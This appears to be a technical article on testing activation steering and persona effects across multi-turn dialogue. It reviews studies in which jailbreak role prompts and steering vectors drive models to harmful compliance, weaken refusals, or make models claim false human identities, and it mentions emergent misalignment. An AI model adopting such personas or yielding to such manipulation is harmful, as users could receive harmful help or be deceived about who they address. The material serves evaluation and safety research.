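# Testing steering and persona effects over several turns of dialogue

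## What steering and persona tests measure

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, by adding a fixed direction to the numbers the model computes internally. Researchers use it, among other things, to change a chat model's persona, which is the character it presents. For example, they can make its replies more flattering, more hostile, or more like a pirate's. Every chat model's default persona is the helpful assistant its developers trained, but a user can often displace it for a while by asking the model to play a role.

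A test of steering or of a persona measures how much the character of the replies has changed and how much their quality has dropped as a result. The evidence is usually one reply to one question. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* that nearly all evaluations of steering are single-turn, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply.

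### How a chat model reads a conversation

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For a chat, the software keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The system prompt, usually at the start, contains instructions for how the model should act. User messages come from the person, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. A chat template, a short formatting script supplied with the model, joins the list into one text and inserts special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes two chat models that are built on the same base model but use quite different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make a model perform drastically worse. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it,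 the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The model's input for each new reply is the whole conversation so far: the system prompt, every earlier user message and every earlier reply. It has no other record of the conversation. The template labels a passage as the assistant's regardless of who wrote it. A researcher can therefore write an earlier reply by hand, swap in one from another model, or write the first words of a reply and let the model finish it, which the same guide describes as prefilling.

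Inside the model, the text passes through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has an activation, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and the running total to which successive layers add their output is the residual stream. Tokens influence one another through attention. Each layer computes three vectors for a token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

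Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values never change once the model has computed them. As Hugging Face's *Caching* explains, the software stores them layer by layer in a key-value cache (KV cache) and reuses them for every later token. In ordinary use the cache only saves time, since recomputing it from the text would give the same numbers. Steering breaks that equivalence: the keys and values of a reply written under steering differ from those that the unsteered model would compute from the same words.

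### Activation steering

The intervention is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is the altered activation that passes to the next layer. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative α pushes it towards the opposite. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in the writing and grading of short answers, gives the example of a vector for "evil", where one sign makes the model more evil and the other makes it more good.

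The vector usually comes from a contrast. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the commonest recipe, the difference in means. Researchers collect N pairs of examples, one with the desired behaviour (p⁺) and one without it (p⁻), run the model on both, record the activations f at one layer, and average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ [f(p⁺) − f(p⁻)]

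Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (5, 2) for flattering replies and (1, 2) for candid ones. The steering vector would be the difference, (4, 0), and steering at strength 0.5 would add (2, 0) to each activation. Whatever the two sets of replies have in common cancels out, but any other systematic difference between them, such as length or enthusiasm, stays in the vector along with the trait.

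The formula leaves several choices open, including where in the text to record the activations. Some researchers average over all the tokens of a reply, while others use the last token before the reply begins. Templates differ in how many tokens they insert just before the reply, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that this can change the best position for extracting a vector.

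Experimenters must also choose which layer to steer. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a malicious system prompt and then steered it back towards honesty or compassion, trying each layer in turn. Steering worked best around the 26th of the model's 80 layers for honesty and around the 29th for compassion. Beyond the 30th, strong uniform steering towards compassion made the text much less coherent. According to Belitsky and colleagues, the choice of layer matters because a change at one layer carries through all the later layers and into later tokens, so small additions can compound into what they call oversteering.

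The strength has no natural unit and its meaning depends on the length of v, so strengths from papers that scale v differently are not comparable. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rescales every vector to length one. Herbster and colleagues scale theirs so that a strength of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the good and bad examples. *Persona Matters* uses the raw difference of means at a strength of 2, which is large enough to shift behaviour measurably and usually too small to wreck the text.

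The last choice is which tokens to steer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four options and reports the smallest strength at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense under each. On a Llama model, that strength was 3 with the vector on all tokens, 5 on all prompt tokens, and 80 on either the last prompt token alone or the generated tokens alone. On a Gemma model, the corresponding strengths were 3, 5, 50 and 50. In a single-turn test, the prompt is one question and perhaps a system prompt, but in a conversation it is the entire history. Steering all tokens in the fifth turn therefore changes how the model processes the user's messages and its own four earlier replies, while steering the generated tokens changes only the reply in progress.

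### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 with an automated pipeline that needs only a trait's name and description. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which reuses the pipeline, lists its parts: five instructions that elicit the trait, five that elicit its opposite, 20 questions for extracting the vector and 20 others for testing it. The pipeline also uses language models as judges to score replies against a written rubric, with one judge for the trait and one for coherence. Researchers have tested it most on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts).

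A persona vector separates one trait from its opposite. The Assistant Axis separates the model's default character from all the others that it can play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built it for three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from editor to ghost, wrote five system prompts for each, and put the same 240 questions to the model under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. An LLM judge sorted out the replies in which the model had not taken on the role, and divided the rest into those that played it fully and those that played it only somewhat, with the model still identifying as an AI. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of the replies in each class separately, so that one role could yield two vectors, a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" for example. Depending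 on the model, the 275 roles gave between 377 and 463 vectors. They collected a further 1,200 replies from the model as its ordinary self and averaged those too. The axis is then, at each layer,

a = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

with only those role vectors that came from replies in which the model played the part fully. Moving along a makes the model more like its default assistant; moving against it makes the model readier to become someone else.

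The definition of the axis depends on the list of roles, since a different list would have a different average. As a partial check, Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the role vectors vary most, without using the default assistant. This direction was close to the axis, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The axis can be used for measurement as well as steering. Projecting a reply's activations onto it gives a number for how assistant-like the model is at that point, which Lu and colleagues use to track persona drift, the model's movement away from its default character during a conversation.

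### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Researchers induce a persona by prompting, steering or fine-tuning a model. A prompt such as "You are a pirate" stays in the history for the whole conversation. Steering changes the model's activations but not the prompt, and the experimenter can switch it on for one reply and off for the next. Fine-tuning, which means further training on example replies, changes the model's weights and so affects every token of every turn.

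The methods can be combined and compared. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) takes a steering vector from a copy of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on unsafe replies, adds it at every token position, and scores the results with the same judge used for the fine-tuned models' replies.

Two methods of inducing the same persona can produce different behaviour, so a test result applies to the persona and the method together. Li and colleagues gave models personality profiles both by system prompt and by steering, then sent them harmful requests and counted unsafe replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, a highly conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when induced by a prompt, but steering towards the same two traits produced unsafe replies 81.8% of the time, the worst result of any persona on that model. The gap remained when they matched the two methods for how strongly the persona showed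 on harmless questions. On Gemma-3-27B, steering was safer than prompting. Across all personas, the model gave unsafe replies to 10.8% of requests under steering and 31.6% under system prompts.

### The single-turn test

In the usual test, the researcher extracts a vector, picks a layer, and prepares a set of questions that were not used in the extraction. The model answers each question once, with no conversation history and with the vector added while it writes. An LLM judge scores each reply for the trait and, in careful studies, for coherence. The researcher repeats this at a range of strengths, with an unsteered or prompted model for comparison, and looks for the strength that produces the most of the trait without degrading the replies too much. Herbster and colleagues, for example, choose the layer, strength and token positions that maximise the trait score while keeping at least 90%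 of the coherence of a well-behaved, unsteered model.

Bas and Novak (2025) applied this design to 50 behaviours in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, which they retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?* in a January 2026 revision. The behaviours fall into five groups: formatting habits such as double spacing, stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they built a vector from five positive and five negative prompts, each paired with 20 questions, and added it at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested strengths from 1 to 20 and used 1,000 test prompts per behaviour, for 50,000 replies in all.

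GPT-4.1 judged each reply, scoring the trait, coherence and relevance from 0 to 100 in separate calls. Bas and Novak combined the probabilities the judge assigned to the candidate numbers, which yields a finer score than taking its single most likely number.

Trait expression followed an inverted U. It rose at low strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then fell as the text broke down. Coherence and relevance declined all the way, approaching zero at the strongest settings. Compared with simply telling the same model to play the part, steering did well on some groups and badly on others:

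| Group of behaviours | Mean trait score, steering | Mean trait score, prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Among formatting habits, steering reliably produced double spacing but often fell below the baseline on capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge an identity requires. For example, adding a "Marie Curie" direction may change the tone of a reply without adding facts about her life.

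The difference between traits and public figures is large enough to take seriously, though it comes from one layer of one small model, and a different layer might have suited the public figures better. The order of the other groups is less certain. Bas and Novak report that in the strength sweep, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. This is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table, although public figures come last in both.

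Over all trials, steered replies also scored lower on quality than prompted ones, averaging 49.3 against about 88 for coherence and 44.0 against about 80 for relevance. A reply can get a high trait score while hardly answering the question. Bas and Novak add that a judge may score an exaggerated performance higher than a subtle one because the trait is easier to detect.

Across the 50 behaviours, how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples lay did not predict how well the vector steered. The correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. Researchers therefore have to generate replies and score them to find out whether a vector works.

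The reliability of the scores depends on the judge. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used a Llama judge to sort steered outputs into normal, on-concept and corrupted. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 94% of 102 items, but half of those items were corrupted text, which is easy to recognise, and the outputs were at most 32 tokens long. This result supports using a judge to detect whether steering has produced the intended concept or corrupted the text. It is weaker evidence that a judge can detect small differences in character in a long answer.

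Researchers keep using the single-turn test because each data point requires only one reply and a few calls to a judge, which makes it practical to test many layers and strengths. If Bas and Novak had run ten-turn conversations instead of single questions, they would have needed 500,000 replies instead of 50,000, plus a way to generate the user's side of every conversation. Even studies of long conversations rely on single-turn tests. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), for example, includes a 20-turn experiment but selects the settings of every steering method on the opening turn.

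The test is also easy to repeat because its input is a fixed text. A second laboratory with the same model, vector and questions can run it without reproducing anyone's dialogue. The fixed input also makes scores easier to compare. Every model, at every steering strength, answers the same question with no earlier steered reply in the history, so a difference in average scores between steered and unsteered replies reflects the steering and noise from the sampling and the judge. In a live conversation, the steered and unsteered models respond to different histories from the second turn onwards.

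## Why one reply can misstate behaviour in a conversation

Steering can affect a model's second reply directly, while the model is writing it, and indirectly, through a steered first reply in the conversation history. A single-turn test has no earlier replies, so it can measure only the direct effect.

Herbster and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Pres and colleagues as evidence that single-turn evaluations systematically overestimate how well steering works. Several of the errors described below do cause overestimates, but others cause underestimates. Telling the two kinds apart requires at least two turns.

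### The four cells of a two-turn design

Let U stand for an unsteered turn and S for a steered one. Two letters then describe a two-turn conversation, so SU means that the experimenter steered the first reply and left the second alone. The user's messages are the same in all four cells, and the experimenter scores only the second reply. The rates in this table are invented for illustration:

| Cell | First reply | Second reply | Second replies that show the trait (invented) |
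|---|---|---|---|
| UU | unsteered | unsteered | 10% |
| US | unsteered | steered | 50% |
| SU | steered | unsteered | 25% |
| SS | steered | steered | 55% |

Four quantities follow from the cells:

direct effect = US − UU = 50 − 10 = 40 points

carry-over effect = SU − UU = 25 − 10 = 15 points

total effect = SS − UU = 55 − 10 = 45 points

interaction = SS − US − SU + UU = 55 − 50 − 25 + 10 = −10 points

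The total effect is the sum of the other three. The direct effect holds the history fixed only if UU and US share the same first reply, word for word, so the experimenter generates that reply once and uses it in both. The carry-over effect compares two different histories, so it includes everything that steering changed in the first reply, such as its length and mistakes, as well as the trait.

The interaction is the difference between the effect of steering both turns and the sum of the effects of steering each alone. In the example, steering the second reply adds 40 points after an ordinary first reply but only 30 (55 − 25) after a steered one. One possible reason is that some of the replies the history had already changed would also have changed under direct steering. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Adding the two separate effects in points gives a prediction of 65%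 for SS. In odds, steering the second reply multiplies the baseline of 1 to 9 by nine and steering the first multiplies it by three, which gives a combined prediction of 3 to 1, or 75%. The invented result of 55% is below both predictions, but a result of 70% would be a positive interaction in points and a negative one in odds.

If a single-turn test of the same vector found the trait in 60% of steered replies and 10% of unsteered ones, it would measure an effect of 50 points. That is 5 points more than the total effect in the conversation and 10 more than the direct effect, which may be smaller there because an ordinary first reply in the history holds the model to its usual manner. The test also does not measure the 15-point carry-over, so a researcher who steered one turn, switched the steering off and assumed that the model was back to normal would be wrong.

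Which quantity matters depends on how a developer plans to use steering. A developer who steers every reply needs the total effect. One who steers only when a monitor flags a problem also needs the carry-over, because the model will continue the conversation unsteered after a steered reply. Researchers have run this kind of switching experiment on real models, but it follows from the arithmetic alone that one number cannot replace all four.

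### A role request and a test question in one message

Many persona tests put the role and the question in the same message, such as "You are a pirate. What should I do about a leaking roof?" A reply full of pirate slang shows that the model followed a request it had just read, but it is weak evidence that the model would still play a pirate one turn later, when the user asks about the repair bill without mentioning pirates. The latest user message influences a model's persona more than earlier ones do, so the test score will usually overstate how well the persona lasts.

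The same design can understate the effect of steering. If the request alone produces the role in 95% of replies, a vector that makes the model more likely to take on roles can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. Lu and colleagues put the role request and the test question in separate turns when they tested whether models steered away from their default character would identify as someone else.

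### Stating a persona and acting on it

A judge reading one reply mostly sees how a character speaks. *Personascope*, an unfinished project on measuring how deeply models adopt personas, also counts the character's goals and beliefs as part of the persona. Those show up in how the model makes choices and responds to disagreement.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures a model's words and choices separately. It steers the model with vectors for altruism, forgiveness and expectations of others during simple economic games, such as the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share. GPT-4.1-mini scores each reply for the trait and extracts the decision, such as the number of dollars shared. Steering shifted both the choices and the stated reasons, but the two could diverge. When they do, a test that scores only the wording would overstate or understate the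 effect on behaviour.

A prompt can also change the reasons an agent gives with little effect on its choices. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave eight models a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. Letting agents see what their peers had chosen made almost no difference to how often they gave in, but it did change their explanations. Of the agents who gave in while seeing their peers' choices, 5.0% cited those choices as a reason, while none of the isolated agents cited peers. Someone reading only the explanations could have concluded that peer pressure affected the agents' behaviour.

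A second turn can also test whether a model will stand by what it said. *When role playing do models believe what they say* follows up with a mild challenge such as "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A model role-playing a belief in the luminiferous aether (the medium physicists once thought carried light) backed down and said the question was beyond its competence. Models with emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples) held to their misaligned claims about half the time. A single-turn test would have recorded a false claim in both cases, missed this difference and overstated the role-playing model's commitment.

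### Steered replies in the history

A steered first reply can influence the second through its text and, if the software keeps the steered key-value cache, through the stored states. An experimenter can separate these effects by running the SU cell twice, once with the cache kept and once with the unsteered model recomputing it from the text. The result with the recomputed cache minus the UU result gives the effect of the text, and the result with the kept cache minus the result with the recomputed cache gives the effect of the stored states.

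A persona can carry over into a new context through very little text. *I am large I contain multitudes* reports an experiment in which models answered yes or no to nonsensical questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. When a model had given its answers after dangerous advice, placing the questions and answers in a new context made it more likely to give unsafe advice there. The answers were unrelated to safety, and each conveyed one bit of information. No steering was stored anywhere, so the persona can only have passed through the text.

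A model's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. To find out why accuracy fell over time, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they added errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

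The results also depend on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that performance breaks down on the running-total task but not on its own simpler task, in which the model only adds one to a counter that it writes out at every step. A persona also differs from an arithmetic error, so these results make it plausible, but do not show, that a steered trait reinforces itself in later turns.

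There is less evidence about the stored states, which could carry the compounding that Belitsky and colleagues warn about from one reply into the next. In one case where researchers measured the effect, it was small. *VERS* (2026) describes a method that shortens a model's reasoning by steering it away from doubt at paragraph breaks, where the model tends to write "Wait" and check its work. Re-running 789 steered answers with and without the intervention showed that the altered cache changed 99.1% of later token probabilities by less than 20%. But that method alters a small fraction of the tokens within a single answer.

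Results look quite different when steering covers whole replies for many turns. In the 20-turn experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Qwen3-8B kept its steered cache throughout and answered a fixed series of follow-up questions. With an ordinary difference-in-means vector, the target concept appeared in 51% of replies over the first three turns and 50% over the last three. The share of replies that a judge rated at least somewhat fluent fell from 65% to 13%, as the model got caught in repetition loops. A test of only the opening turns would have estimated the later concept rate almost exactly but greatly overestimated later fluency. The model was both reading its steered text and reusing the stored states, so the experiment can't show which caused the decline.

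Ignoring the history therefore tends to understate how much of a trait remains after steering stops and how much text quality suffers if steering continues. The error is in the other direction when the history consists of ordinary replies that pull the model back towards its default, as in the invented example.

### Recovery part-way through a reply

A steered model sometimes corrects itself while the steering is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. They asked five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families to explain how to do 38 things, such as calculating a probability, and added a direction unrelated to the task to the model's activations at every generated token. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that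 are often interpretable. McKenzie and colleagues set the strength of each direction so that the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with 90.9 without steering.

Claude 4.5 Haiku scored each attempt within a reply separately, counting a new attempt only where the model explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 replies, and in about half of those the last attempt was better than the first, for a resistance rate of 3.8%. The other four models were all below 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. In one example, the model was steered towards "body positions" and began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an explanation that scored 75, despite a stray reference to Snell's law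 from optics.

To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue from the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. On the same source prompts, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. Off-topic text in the context is therefore enough to prompt a restart, and continued steering hinders the correction.

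McKenzie and colleagues also asked why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Across 447 episodes, steered continuations scored 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction, with the passages matched for length. On-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. They leave open whether the rest comes from the particular wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

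A single-turn test can err in either direction, depending on how much of the reply the judge sees. Cutting replies off after a few dozen tokens excludes later recoveries, so the test overstates the steering. If the judge gives one score to a long reply, a good ending may make up for an opening that strayed, so the score doesn't show how far it went. At a recovery rate of 3.8%, neither problem affects an average much, since even if every recovery moved a score by 75 points, the mean would shift by less than three. But the rate rose to 14.8% when the prompt instructed the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, and a deployed model's system prompt could well contain a similar instruction.

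The experiment with the unsteered model is also evidence about carry-over, because it is a text-only SU cell within one reply. The model usually continued from the steered text but sometimes rejected it. An average carry-over near zero could therefore include some conversations in which the trait persists and others in which the model rejects it.

These results may not transfer to personas. The experiment used concrete, off-topic concepts and excluded abstract ones, including those related to conversational style, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. A slightly more flattering tone, for example, is harder to notice than mentions of body positions in an answer about probability. The measure also misses recovery that the model does not announce. McKenzie and colleagues tried using a judge to detect gradual recovery, but dropped it after a human rater gave an average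 of only 3.3 out of 10 to replies that the judge had rated 8 or higher.

### Directions that depend on the persona

Researchers normally extract a trait vector while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) extracts the vectors again after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different direction under different personas, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and how well probes (simple classifiers that detect a property from the model's activations) worked. Steering vectors and probes may therefore work less well as a model moves away from its default persona.

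Some directions may be less fragile. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. They found a single preference vector that tracked the model's preferences as they shifted across a range of prompts and situations. The two findings are compatible, since a model could represent its preferences the same way across personas but represent assertiveness differently in each, so a researcher has to check each vector.

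If a steering vector extracted under the default persona fits less well once a conversation has changed the persona, a single-turn test under the default will overstate the vector's effect later in that conversation. Comparing steered and unsteered replies under both personas would then show a negative interaction, meaning that steering has a smaller effect under the changed persona. Overlap between the effects of steering and the persona change could equally produce this result. Repeating the steered second turn with a vector extracted under the changed persona would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the effect returns to full size, the original vector was a poor fit.

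### Rare failures over many turns

Suppose a persona breaks down in 2% of replies. A single-turn test with 50 questions has a 36% chance of seeing no failures at all. Yet if every turn carries the same 2% risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a 30-turn conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.02)³⁰ ≈ 0.45

or about 45%. Sinha and colleagues use the same reasoning to work out how long a task a model can complete. With a success rate of p per step, the number of steps that it gets through without error half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(p). For p = 0.98 that is about 34.

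Turns are rarely independent, though, so the 2% failure rate alone is a poor guide to whole conversations. If the same 2% of conversations fail at every turn, the chance of at least one failure over 30 turns is still only 2%. If no conversation fails more than once, it is 60% (30 × 2%), and a single-turn test cannot distinguish the two cases.

Self-conditioning mainly makes failures more frequent after the first one. It cannot change the chance that a conversation has any failures, which depends on how conversations differ from one another and on how the risk changes from turn to turn.

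The marshmallow experiment shows how far off an extrapolation from the first step can be. Bogdanov and colleagues ran it 84,540 times and estimated the risk at each step that an agent still waiting would give in. The risk was nearly constant for some models, spiked at the start for some, and peaked twice for others. Overall, 6.2% of agents gave in at the first step. If that rate had stayed constant, about 72% would have given in by step 20, but only about 17% did. The agents most likely to give in had mostly done so early.

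*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to 36,951 turns of adversarial conversation with nine models. The method separates whether a conversation fails from when it fails, and lets the risk of failure at each turn depend on what has been said so far. Researchers have to observe whole conversations to learn this risk.

### What "corrected" means

A "corrected two-turn protocol" is a single-turn test re-run with the persona and the test question in separate turns and with matched controls. No published standard has this name.

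The separation lets the researcher distinguish following a request from keeping a persona. If the researcher also runs all four cells, they can measure carry-over, which is impossible with a single-turn test. A second question that calls for a decision or challenges the first answer gives some evidence of whether the model acts on the persona as well as voicing it.

Two turns cannot show whether a small carry-over fades, levels off or grows by the tenth turn, or how often a rare failure occurs in a long conversation. The user's second message is fixed in advance, whereas a real user would respond to a strange first reply. A second turn also does not correct for a poorly fitting vector, a judge who mistakes exaggeration for depth, or a steering strength chosen on single questions.

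A single-turn test is enough when the model will be used without conversation history, for example to grade each short answer in a fresh context. It is also enough to show that a vector can produce a behaviour at all, or to discard layers and strengths that produce nonsense on the first reply. Using it to choose among the remaining settings assumes that they would rank in the same order later in a conversation. The 20-turn experiment gives reason to check that assumption, because fluency collapsed while the concept held steady.

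*TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark of unsteered models, compares a model's reply in a multi-turn conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the conversational replies win fewer than half of the comparisons, the conversation has made the model worse. Researchers can run the same comparison on a small sample, with steering on and off, to check whether a single-turn result holds in conversation for a given model and vector.

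## Setting the persona in one turn and testing behaviour in the next

Lu and colleagues ran a two-turn experiment to find out whether a model that has taken on another character is more willing to help with harmful requests. They set the character in the first turn and asked the harmful question in the second. They varied the character but did not steer the model in either turn, so every conversation was UU in the notation of the four cells.

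### A role in the first turn, a harmful question in the second

For the first turn, Lu and colleagues combined a role prompt for each of the 275 characters behind the Assistant Axis with 10 questions, which gave 2,750 openings. The questions were unrelated to the role or to the later harmful request. Lu and colleagues projected the model's reply to each opening onto the axis to give each first turn a single score.

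They then continued each conversation 440 times, each with a different harmful question as the second user message. The questions came from Shah and colleagues' 2023 collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse), which covers 44 kinds of harm, from academic cheating to disinformation. An LLM judge labelled the second replies, and each first turn's score was the share labelled harmful. The full design takes 2,750 × 440 = 1,210,000 second replies per model.

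Harmful second replies tended to be more common when the first reply lay further from the assistant end of the axis. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation in harm rates. First replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far from it sometimes did.

Chance does not plausibly explain the correlation of 0.39 (p < 0.001), but treating all 2,750 points as independent overstates its precision, because each role supplies ten of them. If the 275 roles are the independent units, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.28 to 0.49, rather than 0.36 to 0.42.

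### What the correlation supports

The result supports using the projection as a warning signal. A developer can expect few harmful answers in the turn after a reply that projects close to the default. A reply that projects far from the default is a reason to look more closely, but the next answer may still be harmless. The experiment also shows that a role can affect behaviour one turn later, since the harm rate depended on the role even though the second message never mentioned it.

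The correlation doesn't show that the first reply caused the harm in the second, because the role prompt was still in the history when the model wrote its second reply. A demon prompt would push the first reply away from the default and make the second more harmful even if the first reply had no influence on the second.

Two changes to the design would separate these explanations. An experimenter could delete the role prompt after the first turn, leaving the reply as the only trace of the character. Or they could keep the role prompt and replace the first reply with one the default assistant had written to the same question. If the harm rate stayed high after this replacement, the role prompt would account for most of the effect.

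The existing data would allow an easier check. Each role has ten first replies, one per question. If, within a single role, the replies that project further from the default also lead to more harm, something in the first exchange matters beyond the role prompt. The correlation Lu and colleagues report pools all the roles, so it mixes differences between roles with differences within them.

Lu and colleagues relate behaviour in the second turn to activations in the first, but they don't also analyse the second reply's position on the axis. A reply's position depends mostly on the latest user message, so a harmful question could itself move the model back towards the default or further away from it. Projecting the second reply onto the axis as well would show whether the model was still in character when it answered.

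Distance from the default also doesn't show which character the model has become. In Lu and colleagues' example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. They conclude only that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible, not that it produces them.

Gilg and colleagues also found that the effect of steering depended on the role. They steered with their preference vector instead of the Assistant Axis, and applied the same strength under an evil role prompt and under the default assistant. Under the evil prompt, steering raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95%. Under the default assistant, the same strength produced 45% compliance. On questions that invited self-reflection, where there was nothing to refuse, steering raised a judge's rating of how evil the replies were from 3.14 to 4.9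 under the evil prompt. Under the default assistant, the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every strength.

Gilg and colleagues take this to mean that the vector amplifies whichever persona is active, and that the change of persona causes the extra compliance. The first claim fits the ratings well, but the second is less certain, because a model that showed no sign of evil still complied 45% of the time, which suggests that steering also weakens refusal in some other way. In either case, an experimenter who steers in a two-turn test has to report the role prompt along with the vector, since the same vector can have very different effects under different prompts.

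### Steering within a single reply

The steering evidence in Lu and colleagues' paper comes from tests in which the model writes only one reply. The role is in the system prompt and the test question is in the user message, but both are part of the same turn. Lu and colleagues added the axis at a middle layer to every token, including the tokens of the role prompt.

One of these tests, called role susceptibility, measures whether the model identifies as someone else. It used 50 roles close to the assistant end of the axis, such as lawyer and debugger, because unsteered models usually play these while still identifying as an AI. Each role had four system prompts and five questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?", which makes 1,000 prompts at each steering strength. An LLM judge classified each reply as coming from an AI assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical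 one.

Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to claim another identity. With the debugger prompt, Qwen 3 32B gave its name as Qwen when unsteered, but when steered it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma preferred nonhuman characters, and Llama did each equally often. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted into theatrical, mystical prose. A high rate of claimed identities can come from a model that plays a convincing lawyer or from one that describes itself as the scales of justice, so a test should report each kind of identity separately.

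The other test measures harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues drew 1,100 pairs of a role and a harmful question from the jailbreak collection. Each role is a character likely to comply with the question it is paired with. Without steering, between 65.3% and 88.5% of replies were harmful, depending on the model. When they asked the same questions without the roles, the rate was between 0.5% and 4.5%, which is good evidence that the role prompts caused the harmful replies.

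Steering towards the assistant substantially reduced the rate of harmful replies. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Steering away from the assistant raised the rate a little, which is unsurprising when most replies are already harmful, until very strong steering degraded the text. The judge's labels matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 replies, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points or more between the runs with and without a role, but they could affect small differences between steering strengths.

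These rates don't apply to the two-turn experiment, where the 275 roles were general characters and most had no connection with the harm in question. Some of the questions also address the model as someone already taking part in the activity, which suits a character from the jailbreak collection but not an angel or an editor.

| Claim | Test by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Steering along the axis changes whether a model says it is someone else | One steered reply, 50 roles |
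| Steering towards the assistant reduces harmful replies given in character | One steered reply, 1,100 role-and-question pairs |
| A first reply far from the default tends to precede more harmful answers | Two turns, no steering |
| Steering one reply changes a later, unsteered reply | None of these tests |

A test that combined parts of both designs would measure how well a jailbreak role's effect lasts. The experimenter would put the role in the first turn with a harmless question, then ask the matching harmful question in the second. If the rate of harmful replies fell from, say, 80% to 50%, one ordinary exchange would have removed much of the role's effect. With the same 1,100 pairs, this would take only 2,200 replies per model.

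### Claiming to be a character and acting as one

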